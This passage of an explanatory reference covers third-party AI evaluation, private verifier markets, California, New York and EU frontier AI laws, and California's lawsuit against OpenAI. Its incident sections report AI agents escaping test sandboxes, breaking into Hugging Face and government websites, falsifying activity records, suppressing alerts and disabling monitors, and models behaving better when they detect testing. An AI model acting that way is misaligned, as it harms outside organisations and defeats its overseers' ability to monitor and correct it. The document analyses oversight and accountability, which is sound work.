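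The effect on the models is uncertain. OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the results came out and said the model was better on sycophancy and misuse, but it also said the findings mostly matched what it was already working on. Anthropic reported progress on the same problems in Claude Opus 4.1 without attributing it to the exercise. Bowman and colleagues expected such joint projects to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take a lot of organising. They thought publishing the tests for anyone to run would often work better.

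### What tests before release miss

Many risks begin before a model is released. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a review timed for a launch would have come too late to prevent it. Access to unreleased models helps, but an institute that tests only the model won't learn which permissions staff have given it or whether anyone is monitoring it. The institute could also miss a gap like the one that lasted eleven months in Anthropic's filters, since testers usually work with a version the developer has set up for them.

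Another weakness of voluntary testing is that a careless developer can decline it or keep it short. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that developers choose when and how deeply outsiders assess a model, and that these assessments don't replace internal checks.

Even a thorough test may be weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to draw conclusions beyond the settings in which researchers test a model. Some models can also tell that they are being tested and may behave better because of it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written of models that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where the models believe nobody is watching.

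Evaluators accept much of this but think the tests are still worth doing. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that the results are among the industry's best evidence about safety. Mallen believes there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal. The companies that have worked with the institutes say that repeated testing reveals more than a single check before launch, and CAISI's agreements allow testing to continue after release.

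The objection weakens favourable results much more than unfavourable ones. If CAISI can take control of the computer ChatGPT Agent is using, the weakness is real, even if the test is artificial. If it tries and fails, someone else may still succeed, or the model may do something in real use that it never did in testing. The institutes' work is therefore better evidence that particular flaws are gone than that a model is safe.

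Realistic tests also carry risks. In July 2026, the UK institute ran a hacking exercise with internet access and the models' safeguards lowered. OpenAI (2026), which learned of the incident from the institute, reports that some agents went beyond the simulated networks and used real outside services. The institute's monitoring flagged the activity three days after the exercise began, and staff contained it within about an hour. Two of the 19 events involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved another developer's. OpenAI promised to review how it approves outside tests with internet access or lowered safeguards. Stricter isolation seems sensible, but it will make some tests less realistic.

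Giving outside evaluators more time would be easier. Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade told NPR that they often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and that he expects the problem to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the short notice on the companies' bargaining power and thinks the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

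## Licensed private verifiers

The US government's testing centre has a small budget and needs developers' cooperation, so some people would rather have licensed private companies check AI systems. Elected officials would decide how safe the systems must be, the companies would work out how to test them, and each developer would choose which company to use. California passed two laws on this in September 2026, but they leave out much of what was supposed to make the idea work.

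### From regulatory markets to verification organisations

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, proposed the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The latest version, *Regulatory Markets* (2026), criticizes AI laws for telling developers to manage risks without saying how to measure them or how much risk is acceptable. Canada's toy rules, by contrast, limit how fast a flame may spread across a doll's fabric.

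Industry bodies could write equally exact standards for AI. But some of the choices are political, such as what counts as unfair treatment, and the engineers on those bodies don't answer to voters. Hadfield and Clark would therefore divide the work as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it.
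3. Every developer has to buy the services of one of them, but can choose which one and can switch later.
4. The private regulator sets technical requirements and checks whether the developer meets them. For example, it might collect data from the cars and use machine learning to look for risky driving. The government can also authorise it to impose fines.
5. The government measures the results. If the cars under one regulator crash too often, it can suspend or revoke that regulator's licence.

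The private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency but not on how much safety they demand, because any that fail to achieve the outcomes the government sets should lose their licences. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that this requires the government to have enough expertise to judge the regulators, and that there must be enough business to support several of them. The second condition may be hard to meet for frontier models because there are so few developers.

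Dean Ball proposed a version for frontier developers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He expects AI agents to let small teams do far more of the work of governing, and wants private bodies to compete to find out how. According to Weil's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. Fathom calls the private bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs).

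Fathom's plan is weaker than the original in two ways. Participation would be voluntary, rewarded with some protection from lawsuits. And Scholl points out in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that IVOs would have no power to fine a developer. An IVO's only real penalty would be to refuse certification, and it would lose a paying client by doing so. Even so, in *Private Governance*, an interview with Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, the host of The Cognitive Revolution thought that uncertainty about who is liable for harm from AI would persuade many companies to opt in.

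### What California enacted

SB 813 began as a plan by Fathom, which the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists as the bill's source. According to Fathom's *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast*, the original bill offered companies liability protection if they complied with a private certifier's standards. The January 2026 draft would have created a state AI commission. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, contains neither provision. The governor signed it on 9 September.

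| Part of the proposal | SB 813 as enacted |
|---|---|
| The government sets safety outcomes | No. The state's Government Operations Agency sets criteria for verifiers, but no required level of safety for AI systems |
| The government licenses verifiers | In part. The agency designates IVOs, under rules it must write by 1 January 2028 |
| Developers must use a verifier | No |
| Developers choose and pay the verifier | Yes, at reasonable market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result |
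| Verifiers can penalise developers | No |
| Verifiers can lose their status | Yes. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation |
| Verified developers get legal protection | Not directly. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on changes in its funding. The law doesn't require the report to include anything the IVO found at a developer. When the agency writes its procedures for ending a designation, it must consider conflicts of interest, false statements, poor cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence. The list doesn't include missing a serious violation, although the agency could treat that as a sign of incompetence.

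The second law, AB 1405, requires anyone who sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 to register with the state first (final text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so an audit of whether a developer follows its framework would probably be covered.

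The auditor's report must say whether the client followed its own safety rules on the matters examined, describe any faults, and list what the auditor couldn't see. That list would help readers avoid false assurance, but the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the client. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years. They may not examine their own work or take on a client in which they have a financial interest, other than a reasonable fee. An individual can't work on an audit if she had a significant role in the same subject matter at the client in the previous 12 months.

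An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The final law only prohibits them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could apply the day after it ends. People can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the register. Registering mostly requires supplying information, and the state must announce that it doesn't endorse anyone on the list.

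Neither law creates a regulatory market, because developers don't have to hire a verifier and the state doesn't set a safety outcome that could be used to identify bad verifiers. The laws could still be useful if another law later requires audits, because California will already have a register of auditors and some rules on their independence.

Other legislators have gone further or proposed to. Weil reports that Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five IVOs, and that certification by one would help a company in court but not fully protect it. In July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers.

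### Paying verifiers for what they catch or for what they don't miss

If verifiers' fees can't depend on their results, they may have little reason to pay for expensive tests that might upset a client. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to compare two ways for a government to give them one. With a bounty, the government pays verifiers only for the unsafe companies they catch. With a "vigilant incentive", it pays every verifier but takes the money back from any that misses an unsafe company.

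In the model, companies compete in pairs to be first with a new AI capability. Skipping safety work makes a company faster, but risks a disaster that would cost it the prize. Each verifier chooses to be strict or lax. A strict verifier spends money on good tests and catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, while a lax one saves the money and catches nobody. An unsafe company that is caught is slowed to half the speed of a safe one.

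Companies can see how strict their verifier is before they act, and they follow one of three strategies: always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only if the verifier is strict. Bova and colleagues focus on what they call the dilemma zone, where society would be better off if companies were safe but each company gains by cutting corners. In much of this zone, a strict verifier is enough to make safety the better choice.

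In the paper, being strict costs a verifier 1 unit more than being lax, and the government's payment is 1.2 units per company. The table shows the verifier's profit per company, calculated from the paper's values.

| How companies behave | Bounty, strict verifier | Bounty, lax verifier | Vigilant incentive, strict verifier | Vigilant incentive, lax verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
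| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the verifier is strict | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The last row matters most. Under a bounty, a strict verifier deters these companies from being unsafe, so it finds nothing to report and loses the 1 unit it spent on tests. A lax verifier loses nothing, so verifiers become lax and the companies go back to being unsafe. Under the vigilant incentive, a strict verifier keeps its payment because there were no unsafe companies to miss, and it makes 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. A lax verifier misses the unsafe companies and must return its payment.

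A larger bounty doesn't solve the problem. With a bounty of 2 units, a strict verifier would make a profit of 0.6 × 2 − 1 = 0.2 units if companies were always unsafe. But once companies responded by becoming safe, the verifier would again have nobody to catch and would lose 1 unit, however large the bounty.

Bova and colleagues also simulated 50 verifiers and 50 companies that tend to copy whoever is doing best. With bounties, no verifiers stayed strict in the long run, and companies behaved as if nobody were checking them. With vigilant incentives, many verifiers in the dilemma zone became strict and many companies became safe, but not all. This is partly because, when companies are safe whatever the verifier does, a lax verifier earns 1.20 and a strict one only 0.20 (first row of the table). Verifiers then become lax, and some companies become unsafe again.

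### What the result depends on

The vigilant incentive works in the table only if lax verifiers are very bad at catching unsafe companies. If a lax verifier caught half of them, it would keep its payment a quarter of the time, because it has to catch both companies in a pair. It would then earn 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30, more than the strict verifier's 0.20. The government would have to raise the payment above 1.33 for strict verifiers to earn more than lax ones.

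The model also assumes that the government discovers every violation a verifier misses. This matters more, because verifiers are supposed to make up for the government's lack of expertise. Suppose instead that the government discovers only a fraction q of the missed violations. A lax verifier then expects to keep 1.2 × (1 − q). Being strict pays better only if

1.2 − 1 > 1.2 × (1 − q)

which means that q must be above 1 / 1.2, or about 83 per cent. A government that could find five out of six missed violations at a frontier developer would hardly need the verifiers. A larger payment helps: if it were 5 units instead of 1.2, the government would only have to discover more than one in five. But it would also have to spend about four times as much on each company.

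The case against bounties depends on companies knowing how strict their verifier is, because otherwise they couldn't choose to behave well only under strict ones. That seems realistic, since a developer would quickly learn how many questions its verifier asks and how often it gives way. It's less clear that verifiers and developers learn by copying each other, as they do in the simulations, when there are so few developers. Bova and colleagues admit that large companies may plan further ahead than the simulated ones do.

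Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government regulator that is always strict and just as good at catching violations. The regulator reduced risk more because it never became lax, but it also slowed companies down when the danger was low and society would have preferred them to move faster. Private verifiers stopped testing strictly in those cases, because companies stayed unsafe anyway and the payments didn't cover the cost of strict tests. Bova and colleagues count this as an advantage of the market, but it is one only if the danger is in fact low. They also find that over-regulation matters much less when AI could seriously harm people outside the industry.

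### Whether developers would choose the most lenient verifier

Each company is matched with a verifier in the model, but chooses its own in Hadfield and Clark's proposal. Scholl thinks this choice would ruin the system, and his main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate each bundle's safety. If someone at the agency thought a bundle didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor, so the ratings stopped reflecting the real risks.

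The government had certified the rating agencies, much as it would license IVOs, but this didn't keep them honest. Scholl argues that they had no good reason to be stricter, because a strict agency would have lost customers immediately, while the penalties for leniency came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival. Penalties for auditors can be small too. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000.

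People who buy AI services may not object to a lenient verifier either, if much of the danger falls on others. People who buy a building, by contrast, want it to meet the fire code because they could be inside when it burns.

Supporters reply that the government can revoke the licence of any verifier that is too lenient. They also point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which has tested electrical products for more than a century and is widely trusted even though manufacturers pay for the tests. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman accept that private governance can't replace what only a government can do.

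Weil answers both arguments. A government that could reliably tell when a verifier had been too lenient with a frontier model would need private verifiers less. And UL works partly because the customers who want safe products are usually the people a faulty product would hurt. It also built its reputation while answering to fire insurers, who had to pay when buildings burned down.

The model can be adapted to test Scholl's objection. Bova and colleagues admit that developers would probably pay more for a verifier they expect to be favourable. Suppose developers pay a lax verifier an extra 0.5 units. In the last row of the table, the lax verifier would then earn 0.5 and the strict one still 0.2, so being lax would pay better even if the government discovered every violation. The government could make being strict pay better again by raising its own payment above 1.5 units. But it pays per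 company, so the increase wouldn't help a strict verifier with no clients. If developers are free to leave a strict verifier, they can put it out of business without bribing anyone.

Threatening to revoke licences is a better deterrent, because a licence can be worth far more than one payment. The condition for deterrence is the same for verifiers as for developers. If being lax saves a verifier 1 unit and its licence is worth 10 units in future profits, the government needs to catch it only a little more than 10 per cent of the time. Including the extra fee of 0.5 raises the figure to 15 per cent, which a government might still manage.

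The government would also have to be willing to carry out the threat. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. The market for checking frontier developers could easily end up with two or three verifiers, and closing one might leave developers with few alternatives. The government would also need to discover the leniency in time. A high accident rate would expose a lax verifier of driverless cars within months, but a verifier that ignored a rare catastrophic risk could look competent for years. The licensing reply is therefore convincing for a large market with countable harms, but much less so for frontier models.

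Random assignment would stop developers from shopping around, as it did for plants in Gujarat. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition meant to drive verifiers to invent better tests. This part of his argument is weaker, because companies in the model don't choose their verifiers, yet many verifiers still invest in better tests because their pay depends on not missing anything. Random assignment and a vigilant incentive could therefore work together, provided the government can discover enough of what verifiers miss.

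Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risks would have to pay for the harm, so it would have a reason to hire good evaluators and listen to them. The government would have much less need to discover mistakes itself, because victims would report them by making claims. But an insurer can't lose more than it owns, so it has no more reason than a paid auditor to worry about a disaster big enough to bankrupt it. Weil accepts this and would keep public oversight for the most extreme risks.

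The laws California passed do little about any of these problems. Developers can choose the most lenient IVO, and the state doesn't pay IVOs to be strict. Dropping the liability shield made a lenient certificate less valuable, since a court can discount it, but it also gave careful developers less reason to pay for a demanding audit.

### Who pays evaluators now

Many evaluators don't yet have an income that is both secure and independent of developers. Even METR, which takes no payment from developers, relies on them for access and free computing power. Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest because it will evaluate Anthropic's models while another part of its business helps Anthropic sell AI tools to companies. NPR found that the press releases about the evaluation partnership didn't mention this.

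Auditors have had trouble with such arrangements before. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Accenture hasn't done anything comparable, but it could lose a much larger business relationship if Anthropic disliked its findings.

Independent organisations are much smaller than the companies they study. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), whose founder helped to write the proposal for four assurance levels, had raised 7.5 million dollars by January 2026. Its goal was 13 million, enough to fund 14 staff for two years, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). AVERI works on standards and policy and doesn't plan to conduct audits itself. Its donors include Fathom, current and former non-executive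 employees of frontier developers, and an insurer that specialises in AI. Some donors could benefit from a larger market for audits.

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) put leading AI companies' capital spending at 19 billion to 100 billion dollars each. Even the lowest figure is more than a thousand times what AVERI hopes to raise. The companies can also hire away the people best able to check them. Kahn notes that few people understand both AI and auditing, and developers often make them lucrative offers.

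Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05 per cent of what they invest in general-purpose AI. Each large company would contribute about 10 million to 50 million dollars. By the rough estimates given earlier, even the smallest contribution could probably pay for an audit at the second or third assurance level.

The fund would select and pay the assessors, so a developer couldn't reward a lenient one with more work. An independent nonprofit would run it, and assessors would have to stop assessing a company after a set period. A central fund also paid Gujarat's auditors, but plants couldn't refuse the auditor assigned to them. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, should start the fund and provide the initial money. A developer that disliked a report could then threaten to stop contributing.

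A compulsory levy would remove that threat. Bova and colleagues leave open whether taxpayers, AI companies or users should pay for vigilant incentives, though companies seem the fairest choice because their work creates the need for the checks. California's new registration fees won't serve as such a levy, because auditors pay them and the law limits them to the cost of running the register.

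## Laws on frontier developers and California's suit against OpenAI

Under California's new laws on verifiers, hiring one is voluntary. But since 1 January 2026 another California law, SB 53, has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Illinois, New York and the European Union (EU) have their own laws. But California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, on 16 November 2026, under much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which let it seek a court order and OpenAI's profits as well as fines.

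### What each law requires

| Law | What a large developer must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report the worst incidents, send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Nobody routinely, but the Attorney General can sue |
| Illinois, SB 315 (2026) | Publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it uses outside assessors | An independent auditor, once a year |
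| New York, RAISE Act (takes effect on 1 January 2027) | Publish its safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours | A new state office, and the Attorney General can sue |
| EU, AI Act (duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026) | Assess and reduce the gravest risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission, plus outside evaluators if the developer has signed the Code of Practice |

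The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, targets catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

The law covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Most of the duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

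SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its model, including the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add the results of their catastrophic risk assessment and disclose what part outside evaluators played, if any, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law doesn't require them to use outside evaluators.

The public learns much less about models a company uses only internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their risk assessments for these models too. Under the final version, according to a California State Assembly analysis, developers send summaries to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which must keep them confidential. The California Legislature also exempted the summaries from the state's public records law. Officials therefore read about the risks the company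 chose to assess, and SB 53 doesn't require them to compare the summary with the company's records.

Employees can fill some of that gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law requires anonymous reporting channels and forbids retaliation against people who report catastrophic risks. The Assembly's analysis adds that late amendments removed contractors from this protection, so it may not cover some outside specialists who see a developer's systems.

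Illinois has gone further on checking compliance. Charnock and colleagues quote SB 315's requirement that developers "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". If a developer's framework promises that a monitor will watch every test of hacking skill, an auditor could look for tests that ran without one. Such an audit would have had a fair chance of finding the gap that OpenAI discovered only after July's attack. But if the framework doesn't mention monitors, a developer with the same gap could pass the audit. The developer also hires its own auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old terms.

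California has twice come close to imposing a similar duty. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, Mission Local reports. A draft of SB 53 then included audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an earlier analysis by the California State Assembly. Legislators removed the audit requirement before passing the bill.

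New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 and uses much the same thresholds. It mainly adds a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office may matter more than the deadline, because financial regulators are used to examining reluctant companies.

The EU's AI Act covers more developers than California's law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, one serious enough to affect the whole EU market, if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act sets no minimum revenue. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and protect the model against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Developers that sign it promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models unless,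 for example, the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

The Commission can also act without those evaluators. It can demand documents, appoint its own experts to test a model, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Of all the powers in these laws, the power to restrict or withdraw a model is the closest to the one California's Department of Motor Vehicles used against Cruise. SB 53 gives California's officials nothing like it. Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that EU developers make their disclosures to regulators, whereas California's transparency reports go on a public website. A regulator can see secrets that a company would not publish, but the public then has to trust the regulator to act on them.

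The accord that OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 covers some of what these laws leave out. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it if a company hires a weak auditor or none. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its outside assessors in November, but it had already promised to let evaluators in before it signed, so it is hard to tell what the accord changed.

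### Why OpenAI didn't have to report the attack

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from that office said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local reports that the law didn't cover similar break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's systems either.

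Most kinds of incident qualify under the law only if someone has died or been injured, or a catastrophe has occurred, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face hurt nobody. The Assembly's analysis shows that late amendments narrowed several categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

One category requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion is arguably narrower, because it applies to evaluations designed to bring out this deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and some agents falsified their activity records without being asked to. The state would still have had to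 show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it is debatable whether a few falsified records show that.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the July attack. Critics of Newsom's veto add that compulsory audits might have started sooner without it. Newsom had argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. That concern was reasonable, but the attack came from the kind of developer the bill targeted.

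The emergency office defended the threshold by saying that SB 53 isn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable for a stolen laptop but less persuasive when hundreds of agents break into another company, because the state would want to know about such a failure before a more harmful one happens. The public wouldn't have read the report anyway, since developers send these reports to the state in confidence. The office is required to publish only an annual summary that removes names and combines incidents, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

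Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked for a stronger law in August. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI proposed that developers monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, and that they strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

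The proposed definition would include the attack on Hugging Face. It would apparently exclude agents that break into their own developer's systems or switch off its monitors, because no outside organisation's information is involved. Those incidents are also early warnings, and a company is more likely to be able to keep them quiet. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions by January 2027. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's examples of such updates concern which models and companies the law covers, so legislators may have to reconsider the definition of an incident themselves.

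Breaching the framework is a separate violation, even when there is no incident to report. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by launching GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own framework, which calls for special safeguards on models with a high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders could make this allegation because OpenAI had published the framework. But they had to work from public documents, and only the Attorney General can bring a case.

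The law's first year has therefore produced a public accusation but little evidence of how well developers comply. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The EU's record is even shorter, because the Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for less than four months.

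### What the fines amount to

California can fine a developer up to 1 million dollars per violation, depending on severity. The fines apply to failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about compliance, and failing to follow the developer's own framework. Legislators reduced the maximum from 10 million dollars. New York also cut its maximum fines, from 10 million dollars to 1 million for a first violation and from 30 million to 3 million for later ones. In the EU, the maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

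A fine of 1 million dollars is at most 0.2 per cent of the revenue of any company that counts as large under SB 53. OpenAI's revenue is far above the threshold for that category. Its finance chief said that annualised revenue passed 20 billion dollars in 2025. That figure is unaudited and probably higher than actual revenue for the calendar year, because annualised figures usually project a recent month forward, but it is good enough for a rough comparison. OpenAI has also grown quickly since, so a fixed fine is now an even smaller share of its revenue.

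| Fine or loss | Amount in dollars | Time in which OpenAI takes in as much |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, maximum for one violation | 1 million | 26 minutes |
| RAISE Act, maximum for a repeat violation | 3 million | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| Invented example: a model that earns 1 billion a year is off the market for 19 days | 52 million | 23 hours |
| EU AI Act, maximum | 600 million | 11 days |

The invented example uses 19 days because Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 for that long after the US government's order in June. The real loss could be smaller because customers may buy later instead, but it would have to be about 50 times smaller to equal California's fine.

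The condition for deterrence gives the same result. Suppose the developer of that model could earn about 38 million dollars by skipping a safety test and launching two weeks earlier. If the only penalty were 1 million, skipping the test would be profitable even if the state were certain to find out. The maximum EU fine of 600 million would deter the developer if the probability of detection were above about 6 per cent. But the Commission has to keep fines proportionate, and if it imposed a tenth of the maximum, the probability would have to be above 64 per cent.

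A yearly audit doesn't help much if the fine stays small. If an auditor like the one Illinois requires raised the probability of being fined for a violation from 10 to 50 per cent, the expected cost of a 1 million dollar fine would rise from 100,000 to 500,000 dollars. In Gujarat, honest audits led the dirtiest plants to pollute less because the regulator could close them.

California's fines could add up if a court counted many violations. If a developer promised to monitor every test and left 50 unmonitored, a court might count 50 violations, or one that lasted for months. A developer deciding whether to switch on the monitors can't be sure how a court would count them.

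Frontier developers have much larger reasons than legal penalties to avoid an incident. A company that foresaw a pause in training like OpenAI's after the attack on Hugging Face would have spent far more than 1 million dollars to prevent it. But a company suffers such losses only if its neglect leads to an incident and somebody notices. A legal penalty adds the most when a company skips a test and no harm follows, because the company would otherwise lose nothing.

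### What California alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit covers much more than the attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about it. Bonta argues that OpenAI removed protections from models during tests even though it knew the models could behave deceptively and destructively. He blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

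According to the complaint, OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, "ignored or missed" signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. Ignoring the signs would have been neglect, but missing them could have been an honest mistake by staff.

Bonta also describes incidents elsewhere. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists a June intrusion in which OpenAI's models allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. Agents also allegedly gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that the suit cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts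 and disable monitoring.

OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, and it is impossible to tell how many resembled July's attack without a description of each.

The state makes two legal claims. In the first, Bonta argues that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about safety and by letting agents into other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms a community or a considerable number of people. To win this claim, the state has to persuade the court that the tests' potential harm outweighs their social value. The reasoning resembles the case for controlling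 pollution, because people who have never used OpenAI's products have to pay to protect their computers from its experiments.

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance, and neither claim is brought under SB 53. The state might still use a breach of SB 53 to show that a practice was "unlawful". But the emergency office had already said that the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold, and the only penalty under SB 53 is a fine. The older laws allow broader remedies, and Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and return any money or property it acquired through unfair competition.

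He also seeks a penalty of 2,500 dollars against each defendant for every violation. The two defendants are OpenAI's foundation and its company, so if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be only 400,000 dollars. But courts can count each misleading statement as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about 302 million dollars against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at 1,250 dollars for each misleading communication. The penalty OpenAI faces therefore depends much more on how the court counts violations than on the amount for each one.

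The order could burden OpenAI more than the penalties. If the court told OpenAI to suspend certain tests until it proved that its monitors worked, the company would face the kind of delay it complained about after July. The order would also have a longer effect than a fine, because OpenAI could be held in contempt of court for ignoring it.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened, and said it would keep working constructively with the Attorney General.

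Other developers have had similar problems. METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems, or on written instructions, to keep models under control in tests, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). This is a fair argument about whom the state should sue, but a weaker defence of OpenAI's own conduct, since a practice can be careless even if competitors share it. Bonta said in September that he was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. If other developers think they could be sued next, the suit may deter them, just as a fine on one polluter improved its neighbours' behaviour in Shimshack and Ward's study.

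The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI had said in the autumn that it would provide information about the incident and its response. In the EU, the Commission can fine a developer solely for refusing to provide information it demands.

The suit may reveal who at OpenAI knew about the missing monitors, a question that METR and Redwood's investigation left open. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand internal messages and question employees under oath. OpenAI can't restrict a court as it restricted the investigators. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. But lawsuits are slow, and many end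 in settlements that leave the evidence private. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

### When a safety promise becomes evidence

A company has no general duty to tell the public how it tests its models, but if it does, the Unfair Competition Law requires that the account not be misleading. The state doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company meant to deceive, only that the statement was likely to deceive the people it was addressed to.

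The invented developer from the beginning of this reference might write on its website, "We test every version before release." A single untested release could make that statement of fact false, and the company's own release records would then be the state's best evidence. If it had written "We intend to test every version", an untested release would show only that it had not done what it intended. The state would need more evidence, such as a message showing that managers never meant to pay for the tests.

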